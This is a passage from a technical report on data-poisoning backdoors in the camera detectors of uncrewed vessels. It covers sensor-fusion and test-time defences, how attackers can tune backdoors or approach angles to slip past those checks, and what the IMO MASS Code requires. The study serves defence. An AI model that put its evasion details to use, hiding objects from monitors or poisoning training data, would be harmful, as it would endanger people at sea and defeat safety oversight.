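| No attack, 300 scenes | 0.171 | 0.121 | Not applicable |
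| Altered images that invent contacts, 100 scenes | 0.499 | 0.323 | 0.195, JPEG compression |
| Patches that invent a camera contact | 0.254 | 0.000 | 0.199, training on patches |
| One false AIS or radar contact, 100 scenes | 0.513 | 0.000 | None tested |
| Three false contacts, 100 scenes | 0.645 | 0.514 | None tested |
| Five false contacts, 100 scenes | 0.622 | 0.444 | None tested |

When there was only one false contact, DFCR always rejected it, since no other sensor supported it. It did much worse with three, perhaps because several false contacts can appear to confirm one another. Its performance improved only between three and five false contacts, although the paper describes it as improving as the number rises. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, worked better than DFCR against altered images. The team points out that compression can also erase a distant boat, which could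 be worse than the attack.

The tests of DFCR excluded poisoning, though the team considers it plausible that DFCR would help against it. In the team's example, a poisoned camera model mistakes a buoy for a tanker, and the small radar echo exposes the error. But the tests included only attacks that added false contacts, so the reductions in error of up to 100% don't show how DFCR would respond to a backdoor that makes a real boat vanish.

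DFCR could make a missed camera detection more dangerous. Suppose radar finds a motorboat with a confidence of 0.7 and the camera model misses it. If the radar contact failed all three checks and lost 0.15 for each, its score would drop to 0.25, below the team's detection threshold of 0.3. A planner that treated the score as the probability that the boat is real would then ignore it. An operator who took the low score as a warning might look at the camera image and see the boat. For collision avoidance, a missing camera detection should make the vessel more cautious, and the software should not use it as evidence that the radar contact is false.

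DFCR's radar input also depends on an image model, because YOLOv8 detects contacts in a recording of the radar screen. In the altered-image test, the attack made that model detect radar contacts that weren't there. A poisoned radar model could presumably also miss a real echo. All three models started from public pretrained weights, which might carry a shared backdoor. An ordinary radar tracker that works directly from the echoes would avoid both problems.

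### Small boats on radar and AIS

The strength of a radar echo depends on the radar's quality and height and on the target's range, size, shape and angle, according to *MGN 349*, guidance the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency issued after the loss of the yacht *Ouzo* in 2006. Engineers summarise the target's contribution as its radar cross-section, an area in square metres. Ocean Navigator, a sailing magazine, uses 5 square metres for a typical pleasure boat and 1 for a small inflatable. It estimates that low-power radar on one pleasure boat will usually not detect another much more than a mile away, even in good weather.

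Detection range varies with the fourth root of the cross-section, so the same radar should find the inflatable at about two-thirds of that distance:

$$1852 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^{1/4} \approx 1240 \text{ metres}$$

In calm water, that would be early enough for the head-on encounter at 20 knots, where the boat must start returning echoes at 500 to 630 metres. Detection is harder in rough water because waves also return echoes and can hide a low hull. Marine and Safety Tasmania's *Radar reflector* warns that trailer boats often give very poor echoes in rough seas, and that fibreglass and timber hulls can be even worse.

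A figure of 70% for radar is therefore plausible but far from guaranteed. Larsen and Mathiassen (2026), in *Context-Aware Sensor Modeling for Asynchronous Multi-Sensor Tracking in Stone Soup*, modelled the radar on a Norwegian USV as detecting a target in 40% of scans, at 0.8 scans a second. In the head-on example, the gap takes 39 seconds to close from 800 to 400 metres, enough for about 31 scans. If the tracker needs five echoes in ten scans, the chance of confirming the boat in one set of ten is about 37%. Over three separate sets it is

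$$1 - (1 - 0.37)^3 \approx 0.75$$

Like the earlier camera calculation, this one assumes that each scan is independent. But a boat that sits behind a swell or points its narrow bow at the radar may return a weak echo on many scans in a row.

Radar also has gaps in its coverage. The radar on the Norwegian USV covered 50 to 1,612 metres and had a blind sector of 65 degrees astern, about 18% of the horizon. A boat overtaking from that direction would never trigger a presence check. The vessel's lidar covered the nearest 50 metres well, but lidar has trouble close to shore. Dalhaug and colleagues explain that, without a precise map, an autonomous ferry may not distinguish a kayak from the dock until the kayak moves away.

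AIS adds little for small craft. The RYA's *Automatic identification system (AIS)* lists the ships that must carry it, which are passenger ships of any size, ships of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages and cargo ships of at least 500 on other voyages. Small commercial vessels and cruising yachts are exempt. A radar contact without an AIS signal is therefore normal, and software that lowered its confidence in a contact for that reason would discount many of the boats a camera backdoor is most likely to endanger.

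### How fusion can lose a good radar track

Even when radar finds the boat, the tracker may discard it. Many trackers multiply a track's weight by 1 − *P*<sub>D</sub> each time a sensor fails to detect the target, where *P*<sub>D</sub> is the sensor's assumed chance of detecting it. Fast sensors get many more chances to miss than slow ones. Larsen and Mathiassen's lidar updated ten times a second, so it could miss a distant boat about 12 times between two radar scans. With *P*<sub>D</sub> set to 0.4, that leaves

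$$(1 - 0.4)^{12} \approx 0.002$$

or 0.2% of the track's earlier weight. The researchers measured the effect with HOTA, a tracking score on which 100 is perfect. In a scenario with boats at mixed distances, a radar-only tracker scored 85.6, while the same kind of tracker with lidar added scored 10.1.

Giving the tracker each sensor's detection range stopped it from treating a lidar miss beyond 80 metres as evidence that no boat was there. Averaged over two scenarios, the corrected tracker scored 81.4, compared with 74.3 for radar alone.

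That fix probably would not work for a backdoored camera model. A motorboat at 300 metres in clear weather is well within the camera's range, so the tracker would count every miss in full. Suppose the tracker is set to expect the camera to detect such a boat in 90% of frames. At five frames a second, there are about six frames between radar scans, and six misses would cut the odds that the boat exists from 99 to 1 in favour to about 1 to 10,000. The error is made worse because the tracker treats the six misses as independent evidence when the same trigger caused them all. A separate radar tracker that reports directly to the planner would avoid the problem.

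Some systems instead train a neural network to combine the sensor data. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested two such object detectors on road data. Strong vertical motion blur in the front camera lowered both detectors' mAP by about 25%, although the radar data was intact. Deleting 70% of the radar points lowered it by less than 3%. The detectors often use the camera to propose object locations and keep only the radar points that fit them. If a backdoor removed the camera's proposal for a boat, such a detector could discard the boat's radar echoes too.

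An attacker can also poison a fusion network through its camera images alone. *BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on road scenes, using networks that combine a camera with lidar. BadDet, an attack designed for cameras, succeeded only 6–39% of the time at shrinking a car's bounding box across three such networks. An attack designed to survive fusion succeeded 91–95% of the time. On one network, it made cars vanish in 90–95% of cases. It required tampering with 15% of the training data, and the test used cars that a clean model detected easily. Fusion can therefore block a backdoor made for a camera alone, but a trained fusion network needs the same data checks as the camera model.

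There is little evidence in general on how sensor fusion performs under attack. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, found that researchers had tested, with sensor fusion running, only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or positioning.

### Checking a label against motion

A presence check doesn't help when the camera detects a boat but gives it the wrong label. Reifschneider studied this problem for shore-based sensors. In his scenario, a port has a camera and radar, and a hostile USV tries to approach without the camera recognising it as a threat.

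The first tests applied adversarial patches to images of hulls. The patches hid the USV in 18–29% of attempts when the attacker knew the general type of detector, and in 5–8% when the attacker had to transfer the patch to a different type. None of the 420 configurations made the detector label a hostile boat as harmless. This result is weaker evidence than 420 separate trials would be, because the tests used only 33 to 37 images per detector. If 35 images count as 35 independent trials, zero successes is compatible with a true rate of up to 10%.

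It is also a poor indicator of backdoors, because an attacker who tampers with training can teach the model the wrong label, as the Plymouth flag trial showed.

A hostile boat disguised as a pleasure boat can get a harmless label without any patch. Reifschneider therefore assumed that the camera had been fooled and checked whether the boat's motion matched its label. One check flags a boat that moves unusually fast for its class. The other flags an unusually high closing rate, the speed at which the boat nears the port installation. For pleasure craft, the cutoffs were 21.9 knots for speed and 10.9 knots for closing rate.

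There are no public recordings of USV attacks, so the test used recorded AIS tracks of ordinary boats, with the last part of each replaced by a simulated attack. When supposed pleasure craft headed straight for the installation at 15 to 20 knots from within 4 nautical miles, the closing-rate check flagged 94–95% of them. The speed check flagged about 12%, mostly boats whose real tracks had also set it off. Together, the checks raised false alarms on 4.9% of ordinary encounters but on 12.3% of those with pleasure craft.

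An attacker can avoid the closing-rate check by approaching at an angle. At 20 knots and 60 degrees off the direct line, the closing rate is about 10 knots, just under the cutoff, and the two checks together flagged only 27%. The angled approach is longer, but a late turn towards the installation leaves little warning.

Using these checks for a USV's own collision avoidance would require several changes, and no published study appears to have tried it:

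- The port installation stands still, but a USV moves. Two boats that meet head-on at 10 knots each close at 20 knots, so the pleasure-craft cutoff would flag ordinary traffic. The software would need to subtract the USV's own motion first.
- The closing-rate check needs at least five minutes of track. Radar that reaches 1,612 metres gives only 157 seconds at a closing speed of 20 knots.
- AIS tracks stood in for radar, so the false-alarm rates don't include lost radar tracks, wave echoes or echoes matched to the wrong boat.

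A simpler check, comparing an object's label with its motion, may still be useful. If the camera labels an object a buoy and radar shows it moving at 10 knots, one of them is wrong, and the vessel should treat the object as a boat. This check would miss a sailing yacht labelled as a motorboat, since both can move at 6 knots, and a drifting boat labelled as a buoy. The planner needs to give way to anything on a collision course, whatever its label.

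### Alarms that watch the camera model

When radar finds nothing, software has to check the camera model itself for signs of trouble. One simple sign is a boat disappearing from open water at 250 metres in clear weather. The software could raise an alarm whenever a confirmed track ends without the boat leaving the view, passing behind something or fading into haze. Many triggers would probably cause this kind of loss at sea, because the detector may find the motorboat at 800 metres and lose it once the trigger appears large enough in the image to work. To avoid the alarm, an attacker would need a physically larger trigger that works before the camera first confirms the boat.

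An unfamiliar-input alarm measures how much an image differs from the model's training images. It can warn of fog, a dirty lens or a harbour unlike any in the training data. It is poorly suited to detecting backdoors, because the attacker put the trigger in the training data. Developers could fit the alarm to a separate set of trusted images, but a trigger such as an ordinary flag on a boat might still look normal.

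Other alarms alter each image and check how the detector's output changes. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes one such technique, STRIP. Methods based on it look for detections that persist when the software adds noise or overlays to the image. Like Detector Cleanse, these methods are of little use when the backdoor hides a boat from the detector.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, developed an alarm called TRACE that also looks for hidden objects. It makes two tests on each image:

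1. It blends in about 30 faint backgrounds and measures how much each object's confidence varies. A false object created by a trigger tends to keep a steady score.
2. It pastes an easily recognised object, such as a stop sign, at many positions. If a trigger suppresses detections around it, the detector loses the stop sign nearby. If the stop sign covers the trigger, hidden objects may reappear.

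In tests on everyday photographs and synthetic traffic signs, TRACE's average ROC-AUC was 0.82 to 0.91. On COCO, it scored 0.86 to 0.88 for a backdoor that hides objects and 0.75 to 0.82 when the trigger was an arrangement of ordinary objects. Detector Cleanse averaged about 0.65 in the same study, and STRIP scored close to chance.

An attacker who knows about TRACE can train the backdoor to avoid it, with some trade-off. In one such test, the hiding attack still worked 75% of the time, while TRACE's score fell to 0.58.

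TRACE needs about 80 extra runs of the detector for each image. At a tenth of a second per run, roughly what the Plymouth team's ordinary models took, one check would take 8 seconds, so nine would fit in the 78-second encounter. That might be enough, but an eight-hour voyage would include 3,600 checks, and a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 36 false alarms. Nobody appears to have tested TRACE on maritime images, where a pasted stop sign could easily cover a distant boat along with its trigger.

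### Who responds to an alarm

An alarm from any of these checks must reach a system that can change the vessel's course or speed. One option is an independent safety controller, a small program that can override the main planner. It would use radar tracks, and perhaps lidar at close range, to slow the vessel when too little time remains before a predicted collision. It would have to work without the camera model, unlike the module that takes over on Bauza when the satellite link fails. A simple controller is easier to test than the full planner, but it can't judge traffic rules well, so it is safer to have it slow the vessel than choose a turn.

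The other option is to ask a remote operator, who can often settle the disagreement by looking at the camera picture. But the alarm has to direct the operator's attention. Reifschneider cites a simulated surveillance task in which two-thirds of operators missed an obvious event in the area they were watching, and experienced staff did no better than novices. A useful presence alarm would mark the radar contact's bearing on the camera picture and enlarge that part, because an operator could easily miss a low confidence number in a corner of the screen.

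Even with a good display, the operator may not have time to steer clear. If the presence check raises an alarm at 600 metres in the head-on encounter, with the vessels closing at 20 knots, 58 seconds remain. An operator who needs 20 seconds to take control has 38 left, and the USV needs 39 to move 100 metres off its line. The USV should slow down as soon as the alarm sounds and let the operator cancel the slowdown. Dropping from 10 knots to 4 would increase the 58 seconds to as much as 83, depending on how quickly the USV slows.

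If radar tracks 70% of the boats that the trigger hides and the vessel responds successfully to 90% of the resulting alarms, it avoids 63% of the collisions that the trigger would otherwise cause. Better operators or software can raise that figure to at most 70%. Avoiding more collisions requires better radar, another independent sensor or a lower speed.

### Is it safe to stop?

Many designs respond to serious doubt by entering a fallback state, a predefined condition such as stopping or holding position. Stopping gives the other boat more time to react, but it doesn't remove the danger. The USV run over on Lake Erie was holding position, and the boat hit in the US Navy's July 2025 test had stalled.

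A vessel dead in the water can't steer with its rudder, may swing across a channel and may be hard for others to see. Other boats may also have planned around the course it was holding. The best fallback therefore depends on the place:

| Fallback | Where it works best | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down but keep steering | Most places, while radar still works | The boat may be one that radar can't find |
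| Stop and hold position | Open water with little traffic | Another boat hits the USV |
| Leave for a preselected waiting area | A channel or harbour entrance | The vessel has to cross traffic with a faulty look-out |
| Hand control to an operator | Anywhere with a reliable link and enough time | The operator reacts late or the link fails |

Lights, a sound signal and an AIS message would make a stopped USV easier to notice. They would not help if the other boat's helmsman wasn't looking or had no AIS receiver.

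An attacker could exploit a vessel that stops too readily. Someone who wants to board a USV, delay a survey or block a channel may only need to make it detect an obstacle that isn't there. Every attack in the Plymouth tests used false contacts for a similar purpose. Requiring two sensors to agree doesn't reliably prevent this. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan (2026) added matching false objects to camera and lidar data from 400 road scenes and fooled a perception model 85.5% of the time. He simulated the sensor data rather than building equipment for a physical attack, which would be harder, especially from a moving boat.

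False alarms can also make a collision more likely. If the presence check sounds ten times a day and nothing is ever there, operators may start to cancel it without looking, or a developer may make it less sensitive. The vessel could limit the harm from false alarms by responding in stages, slowing down at the first alarm and stopping only if the radar contact stayed on a collision course. It could resume its normal speed once the contact had passed or an operator had checked the picture.

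In open water, an unnecessary slowdown usually delays the vessel by a few minutes, while ignoring a real boat can kill people. Caution is therefore the better choice even if most alarms are false. In a busy channel the difference in harm is smaller, because a sudden stop can itself cause a collision. An operator who can't accept frequent slowdowns there should keep the vessel out of the channel until someone is ready to take control.

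## What regulators and classification societies require

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted the MASS Code in May 2026. IMO (2026) presented it as a way to bring "AI-enabled" ships safely into global shipping, but the Code never mentions machine learning, training data or data poisoning, and its chapters and annexes don't mention AI. These omissions are probably deliberate, because one of the Code's stated principles is technology neutrality. Several clauses still apply to a backdoored detector, and a strict regulator could use them to demand much of the evidence described in earlier sections. However, a regulator that applied them leniently could approve a vessel without asking who supplied its training images.

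### Which vessels the Code covers

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary. It applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, and to the remote operations centres that control them. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) gives the lower size limit as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of enclosed volume. That corresponds to about 1,900 cubic metres, far more than a typical survey USV encloses.

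The Code's full text, in the annexes to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026), also excludes warships and government ships used only for non-commercial service. The uncrewed vessels in the four accidents described earlier were all too small for the Code to cover, and the Lake Erie vessel also belonged to a government agency. But IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels as far as practicable, so a national authority could use it to assess a survey boat.

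The Code's size limit excludes small USVs, which are the vessels most exposed to a camera backdoor because they may have only a camera. A ship within the Code's scope has other equipment that could reveal errors by its camera model, since SOLAS already requires cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more to carry radar and AIS.

### National rules for smaller vessels

The United Kingdom's Workboat Code applies to small commercial vessels under 24 metres in load line length. Its third edition, in force since December 2023, has an annex for remotely operated unmanned vessels. The annex is presumably better suited to a vessel whose operator watches the camera picture than to one that steers by its own detector. MAIB is examining the regulations for uncrewed vessels as part of its X18 investigation, so its full report may show how well they work in practice.

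US guidance is recent and not binding. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026), a work instruction dated 1 June, carries a disclaimer that it imposes no legal requirements. A month later, the Coast Guard issued a notice because several operators had run uncrewed vessels in and near major West Coast port approaches without first contacting the local Captain of the Port, the officer responsible for port safety.

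The notice, reproduced in MarineLink's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (2026), strongly recommends that operators notify that officer as early as practicable, contact the nearest command centre and supply the information listed in the work instruction. Notification lets the Coast Guard warn other traffic, which might have helped on Lake Erie. But the notice doesn't cover how a vessel detects other boats or how its developer should test it. The NTSB has recommended that the Coast Guard set national standards for collision avoidance, which would address that gap.

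DefenseScoop reported that officials at a House hearing in December 2025, including Andrew Von Ah of the Government Accountability Office, raised the problem that current statutes require Coast Guard vessels to have human look-outs to help prevent collisions. If Congress relaxed that requirement for uncrewed vessels, it would remove a safeguard that a camera backdoor cannot affect.

### Hazards and independent safeguards

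A backdoor fits most easily into chapter 7 of the MASS Code, on risk assessment. The hazards to consider include cyber incidents, software failure, and "systematic" and "systemic" hazards. The Code defines a systematic failure as the result of inadequate work processes at any stage of a system's life, which would include training a detector on images that nobody checked. A systemic failure comes from a flaw in how the system is put together, including unforeseen dependencies between its parts.

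Bauza had such a dependency because its operator's overlay and its lost-connection module shared a detector. Under chapter 7, safeguards should consist mainly of independent layers, with more layers where the risk is greater, and should allow for foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. An assessor who applied this strictly would count Bauza's overlay and module as one layer against a detector failure.

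The Code doesn't settle whether poisoning is "foreseeable". A developer could argue that it isn't, because nobody has documented a backdoor in the perception system of a vessel in service. A regulator could answer that the Plymouth team demonstrated one at sea in 2023. The regulator has the better argument, since a designer shouldn't need to wait for a successful attack.

The Code calls for assessors with relevant expertise, as required by the Administration (the maritime authority of the country where the ship is registered). If the Administration doesn't require someone who understands attacks on machine learning, the assessment may go ahead without one. The Code's footnotes suggest using STPA or RBAT. Either could identify the consequences of failing to detect a boat, even if none of the assessors knew about data poisoning.

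### When the vessel doesn't know that it has failed

In Chapter 8, the operational design domain (ODD) sets the limits for an individual system, and the operational envelope sets them for the whole vessel. Each system should be able to detect whether it is still within its ODD. A vessel that leaves its envelope should enter a fallback state.

A fallback state works well for fog, high waves or a broken camera, because the vessel can measure those conditions. But suppose a motorboat carrying the backdoor's trigger approaches on a clear day with light wind and little traffic. Every measured condition is within limits, and the detector reports an empty sea with no error message. The vessel therefore does not enter its fallback state, however well the developer designed and tested that state.

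A developer could fix this by making agreement between sensors a condition of the ODD. For example, the camera model might count as within its ODD only while it detects the objects that radar tracks within 600 metres. A presence check would then show when the camera model had left its ODD. The Code allows this but doesn't require it.

Even then, the vessel might not slow down. Under the Code, one system can leave its ODD while the vessel as a whole stays within its envelope, a condition called a degraded state. Carrying on is reasonable if an independent radar tracker can still guide the vessel around other boats, but dangerous on a design such as *Solgenia*'s, where the lidar tracking also depends on the camera's bounding boxes.

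The Code also relies on remote operators, who should always be able and prepared to take over, with "ample time" to understand the situation. No regulator could reasonably call the 24 seconds left in the earlier head-on example ample, but the Code gives no minimum.

In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president at the American classification society ABS, describes an industry shift from fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones. If that is right, more vessels will have a human who could notice a boat the detector missed. An operator watching unprocessed video is more likely to notice it than one who relies on the detector's boxes.

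One clause in the Code's chapter on alerts could help reveal a shared backdoor. Under it, the system should treat an abnormal situation as an alarm if it concerns more than one vessel. If, on the same afternoon, three vessels with the same model file each missed a boat that radar had found, an operator who saw all three events would have more reason to suspect the model than three operators who each saw one.

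But the same chapter calls for systems that can minimise the number of alerts, especially high-priority ones. At the detection rates assumed earlier, ordinary misses trigger about three presence-check alarms a day on one vessel, or 60 across a fleet of 20. A designer could cite the Code to justify suppressing many of them. The approving authority should ask for evidence that none of the suppressed alarms are for real boats on a collision course.

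### Training data and logs

The one-sentence provision on data quality calls for data management systems that ensure accuracy, integrity and quality, but does not specify which data. A developer could read it as covering only charts, sensor readings and radio messages, and never mention the images used to train the detector.

Chapter 10, on software, comes closer by calling for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation". If an authority counted training images as data sources, it could ask for the list of datasets, the names of the labelling contractors and the origin of any pretrained weights. The provenance controls described earlier would then become part of the approval. Another clause in the chapter would make the software traceable to the organisations that developed it.

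A source can be auditable without anyone having inspected it. An inspection can also miss a clean-label attack such as Lee and Lee's, so a dataset with complete records could still be poisoned.

Chapter 10 also contains a brief clause against "unintended bias" in software, which would cover an accidental shortcut like the striped boat cover in the earlier example. A planted backdoor is intentional, so it fits better under the chapter's clause on security risks. Tests often can't distinguish an accidental shortcut from a backdoor, so a developer would do well to investigate both under whichever clause the regulator prefers.

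The Code is more specific about logs. Systems should store data for at least 30 days, protect it during an accident and keep enough detail to reconstruct the vessel's operations, including automated decisions. Investigators should be able to obtain the data on request. The SOLAS rules on voyage data recorders also apply. If X18 had followed these provisions, its records might have survived the sinking.

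It isn't clear whether a complete record has to include the raw camera images. At the rate calculated earlier, one camera would produce about 81 terabytes of images in 30 days, while the detector's outputs would take up about 7 gigabytes. A developer therefore has a strong incentive to keep the outputs and discard or heavily compress the images, but an investigator would need the images to find the trigger.

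The logging clause covers the vessel's operations and doesn't require keeping old model files or training data. Thirty days would also be too short a time to keep them, since an investigation like the one on Lake Erie can take more than two years.

### Look-out and override

Under the navigation requirements in Chapter 16, the autonomous system should continuously monitor all information necessary for safe navigation, predict how the situation will develop and take timely action in line with COLREG. The chapter doesn't specify which sensors to use, how small a boat they must detect or at what distance. A backdoored detector could pass every ordinary test of these provisions and violate them only when the trigger appears.

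The override provision is stricter. The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, independent of that system and able to take effect immediately. An operator who spots the hidden boat could then steer away even if the planner still reported clear water. But the independence applies only to the controls, so a vessel could comply even if all the operator's information about traffic came from the backdoored model.

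The software chapter partly addresses this with a clause that operators should have the means to check the accuracy of the system's output at any time. They could do that with an unmarked camera picture beside an ordinary radar display, but not with the detector's overlay alone, because they would be checking the model against its own output.

### The test plan and software updates

Approval has five steps: preliminary design, preliminary approval, testing, final approval and operation. Before testing begins, the developer submits a verification and validation plan. According to annex 1, the plan should cover high-risk functions, cybersecurity features, the response to faults, fallback states, and incorrect or unexpected inputs.

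The last item gives a regulator good grounds to ask for the injected-error tests described earlier, in which the developer deletes a boat's bounding box. But the plan takes its high-risk functions from the risk assessment, so if the assessment overlooks a failure of the camera model, the plan could omit these tests too.

The Code also limits the use of simulation, which may supplement full-scale trials but shouldn't replace them. Under a provisional certificate, a vessel can begin operating before those trials if its individual systems have passed their tests and the authority has accepted any simulation results. The authority sets where and for how long the vessel may operate, and the vessel should have extra safeguards in the meantime. An escort boat with a human look-out would be a sensible safeguard.

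Updates are harder to regulate. Chapter 5 calls for an additional survey after major modifications to autonomous functions, which may include updates that could affect the "compatibility, security and stability" of any software. If a developer retrains a detector on 5,000 new harbour images and installs a model file with the same format and size, the software is as compatible and stable as before. Whether the update is judged to affect security depends on whether anyone considers the new images a possible route for an attack.

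A short check after each retraining would be a reasonable compromise between requiring a full survey and requiring none. If every retraining required a full survey, a developer who retrained monthly would need twelve a year and might leave known weaknesses unfixed to avoid the cost. With no survey, an attacker could wait until the vessel had its certificate and poison the next update. For the short check, the surveyor could confirm the model's hash, review where the new images came from and rerun a fixed set of tests. The Code leaves room for this because the developer proposes the survey requirements for novel systems, and these go into a record attached to the certificate.

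### Classification societies and cyber rules

The registering country's authority can delegate certification to an organisation it recognises, usually a classification society. Many societies belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose unified requirements members adopt into their own rules. The MASS Code's footnotes refer to three of them:

- E22 covers computer-based systems. It sorts them by how serious a failure would be and sets requirements for developing, testing and changing their software.
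- E26 covers the cyber resilience of the whole ship, including an inventory of its hardware and software.
- E27 covers the security of individual onboard systems, with functions such as user authentication and protection against malicious code.

E26 and E27 apply to new ships contracted for construction from July 2024. They are most useful against an intruder who tries to replace a clean model on the vessel with a poisoned one. They offer much less protection when the developer has unknowingly trained the backdoor into the approved file, because malware scanners look for harmful code and the backdoor is stored in the detector's numerical weights. The MASS Code's requirement to authenticate transmitted data has the same limit. Authentication can confirm that an update came from the developer, but the developer may have unknowingly sent a backdoored model.

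If someone finds a backdoor in a model, the E26 inventory could show which vessels have that model, provided the inventory lists the model version separately from the camera and its software. On Bauza, the station's software records had no specific entry even for the camera module.

Individual societies have added their own guidance. DNV has a class guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships and a separate recommended practice on assuring AI-enabled systems. ABS, Lloyd's Register, Bureau Veritas and ClassNK have published requirements or guidelines for autonomous or uncrewed vessels. Before treating a class certificate as evidence against poisoning, a buyer should ask whether the surveyor examined the training records and saw the vessel avoid a boat without the camera's detections.

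### The road to a mandatory code

IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary Code before making it binding:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 14–18 December 2026 | The Maritime Safety Committee works on a framework for the "experience-building phase" |
| 2028 | Work begins on the mandatory code |
| By 1 July 2030 | Adoption |
| 1 January 2032 | Entry into force |

IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee (14 to 18 December 2026)* (2026) gives the December dates, so as of early December the session has not yet taken place. The committee's working group had hoped to draft the framework in May but ran out of time. According to the main volume of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026), several delegations thought the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The group kept 2030 as the target for adoption but accepted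 that it might have to reconsider.

The framework matters for backdoors because the working group is due to decide what data governments and operators should report. Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry association One Sea has called for standardised data collection. If the form records only accidents, a backdoored model will look like any other until it causes one. Operators could also report the model version, how many times the developer has retrained it and how often radar tracked a nearby boat that the camera missed. A jump in these misses after an update would be worth investigating, whether an attacker or a bad batch of images caused it.

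### Are goals enough?

The Code is largely goal-based, meaning it sets the result and lets the developer choose how to achieve it. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* describes the Code's adoption as a milestone in keeping regulation in step with rapidly developing ship technology. A rule that required a specific backdoor scanner could become outdated, and international rules take years to amend. ODSCAN, for example, had strong results in 2024, but two years later it caught none of the backdoors in another team's tests. If a regulator had made it compulsory after the 2024 results, it could by then have been giving developers false confidence.

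A goal also applies to equipment that the drafters didn't have in mind. The provision on independent safeguards is as relevant to a poisoned lidar network as to a poisoned camera model. Requiring a detailed camera test would not help with the lidar network and would burden a vessel that had no camera.

The objection is that the Code doesn't define what counts as reaching the goal. Its basic standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, but it gives no figure, and the developer and the authority agree on the criteria. One authority might require 95% confidence that the vessel collides in fewer than one encounter in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 independent encounters without a collision. Another could issue the same certificate after 10,000 collision-free encounters, which would support only a limit about 30 times higher at the same confidence.

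Authorities also differ in what they can check. IMO's committee noted that many developing countries have limited technical expertise for overseeing autonomous ships. An authority without a machine-learning specialist may have to trust the developer's account of its model. An authority can also agree to waive whole chapters of the Code's section on specific functions, including navigation, depending on how the vessel will operate.

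The objection is unusually strong for backdoors. For most hazards, experience gradually corrects a weak test. If a vessel handles badly in waves, its operator will notice and the next approval can be stricter. But a backdoor may cause no trouble until an attacker uses it, so the regulator would learn very little from years of good service.

IMO could address backdoored perception without naming a technology or a scanning method. The chapters on specific functions in its code for autonomous ships already pair each broad goal with more concrete "expected performances". A new expected performance under situational awareness could require the vessel to avoid another craft even when any single perception model fails to report it. A developer could test this by deleting a model's detections, and the test would remain valid whatever triggers attackers invented later. IMO or IACS could set the distances,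 boat sizes and number of trials in guidance, which is easier to revise than the code.

### What evidence each requirement would produce

The table assumes that the authority applies each requirement to the camera model.

| Requirement | Evidence the developer might submit | What it would show about a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safeguards (MASS Code, chapter 7) | A diagram of which safeguards use the detector | Whether one bad model could defeat several of them |
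| ODD and fallback (chapter 8) | Tests of the limits and the fallback state | Little, unless disagreement between sensors triggers the fallback |
| Data quality (chapter 9) | Records of checks on images and labels | Whether someone looked for tampering, if the clause covers training data |
| Logging (chapter 9) | At least 30 days of operating records | After an accident, what the detector missed, and possibly the trigger if raw images survive |
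| Auditable data sources (chapter 10) | A list of datasets, labellers and pretrained weights | Who could have tampered with the model |
| Situational awareness (chapter 16) | Detection trials in ordinary conditions | Almost nothing without the trigger |
| Independent override (chapter 16) | A timed handover to the operator | Whether the operator could act after noticing the boat |
| Test plan (annex 1) | Simulator runs and sea trials with detections deleted | Whether the vessel avoids a boat that its camera model misses |
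| Survey after changes (chapter 5) | The new model's hash, data records and repeated tests | Whether an update brought in unchecked data, if retraining counts as a major change |
| IACS E22, E26 and E27 | Software change records, an inventory and security tests | Which vessels have the affected file, and whether an intruder could easily replace it |
| US Coast Guard notice of July 2026 | Advance notice of the operation | Nothing |
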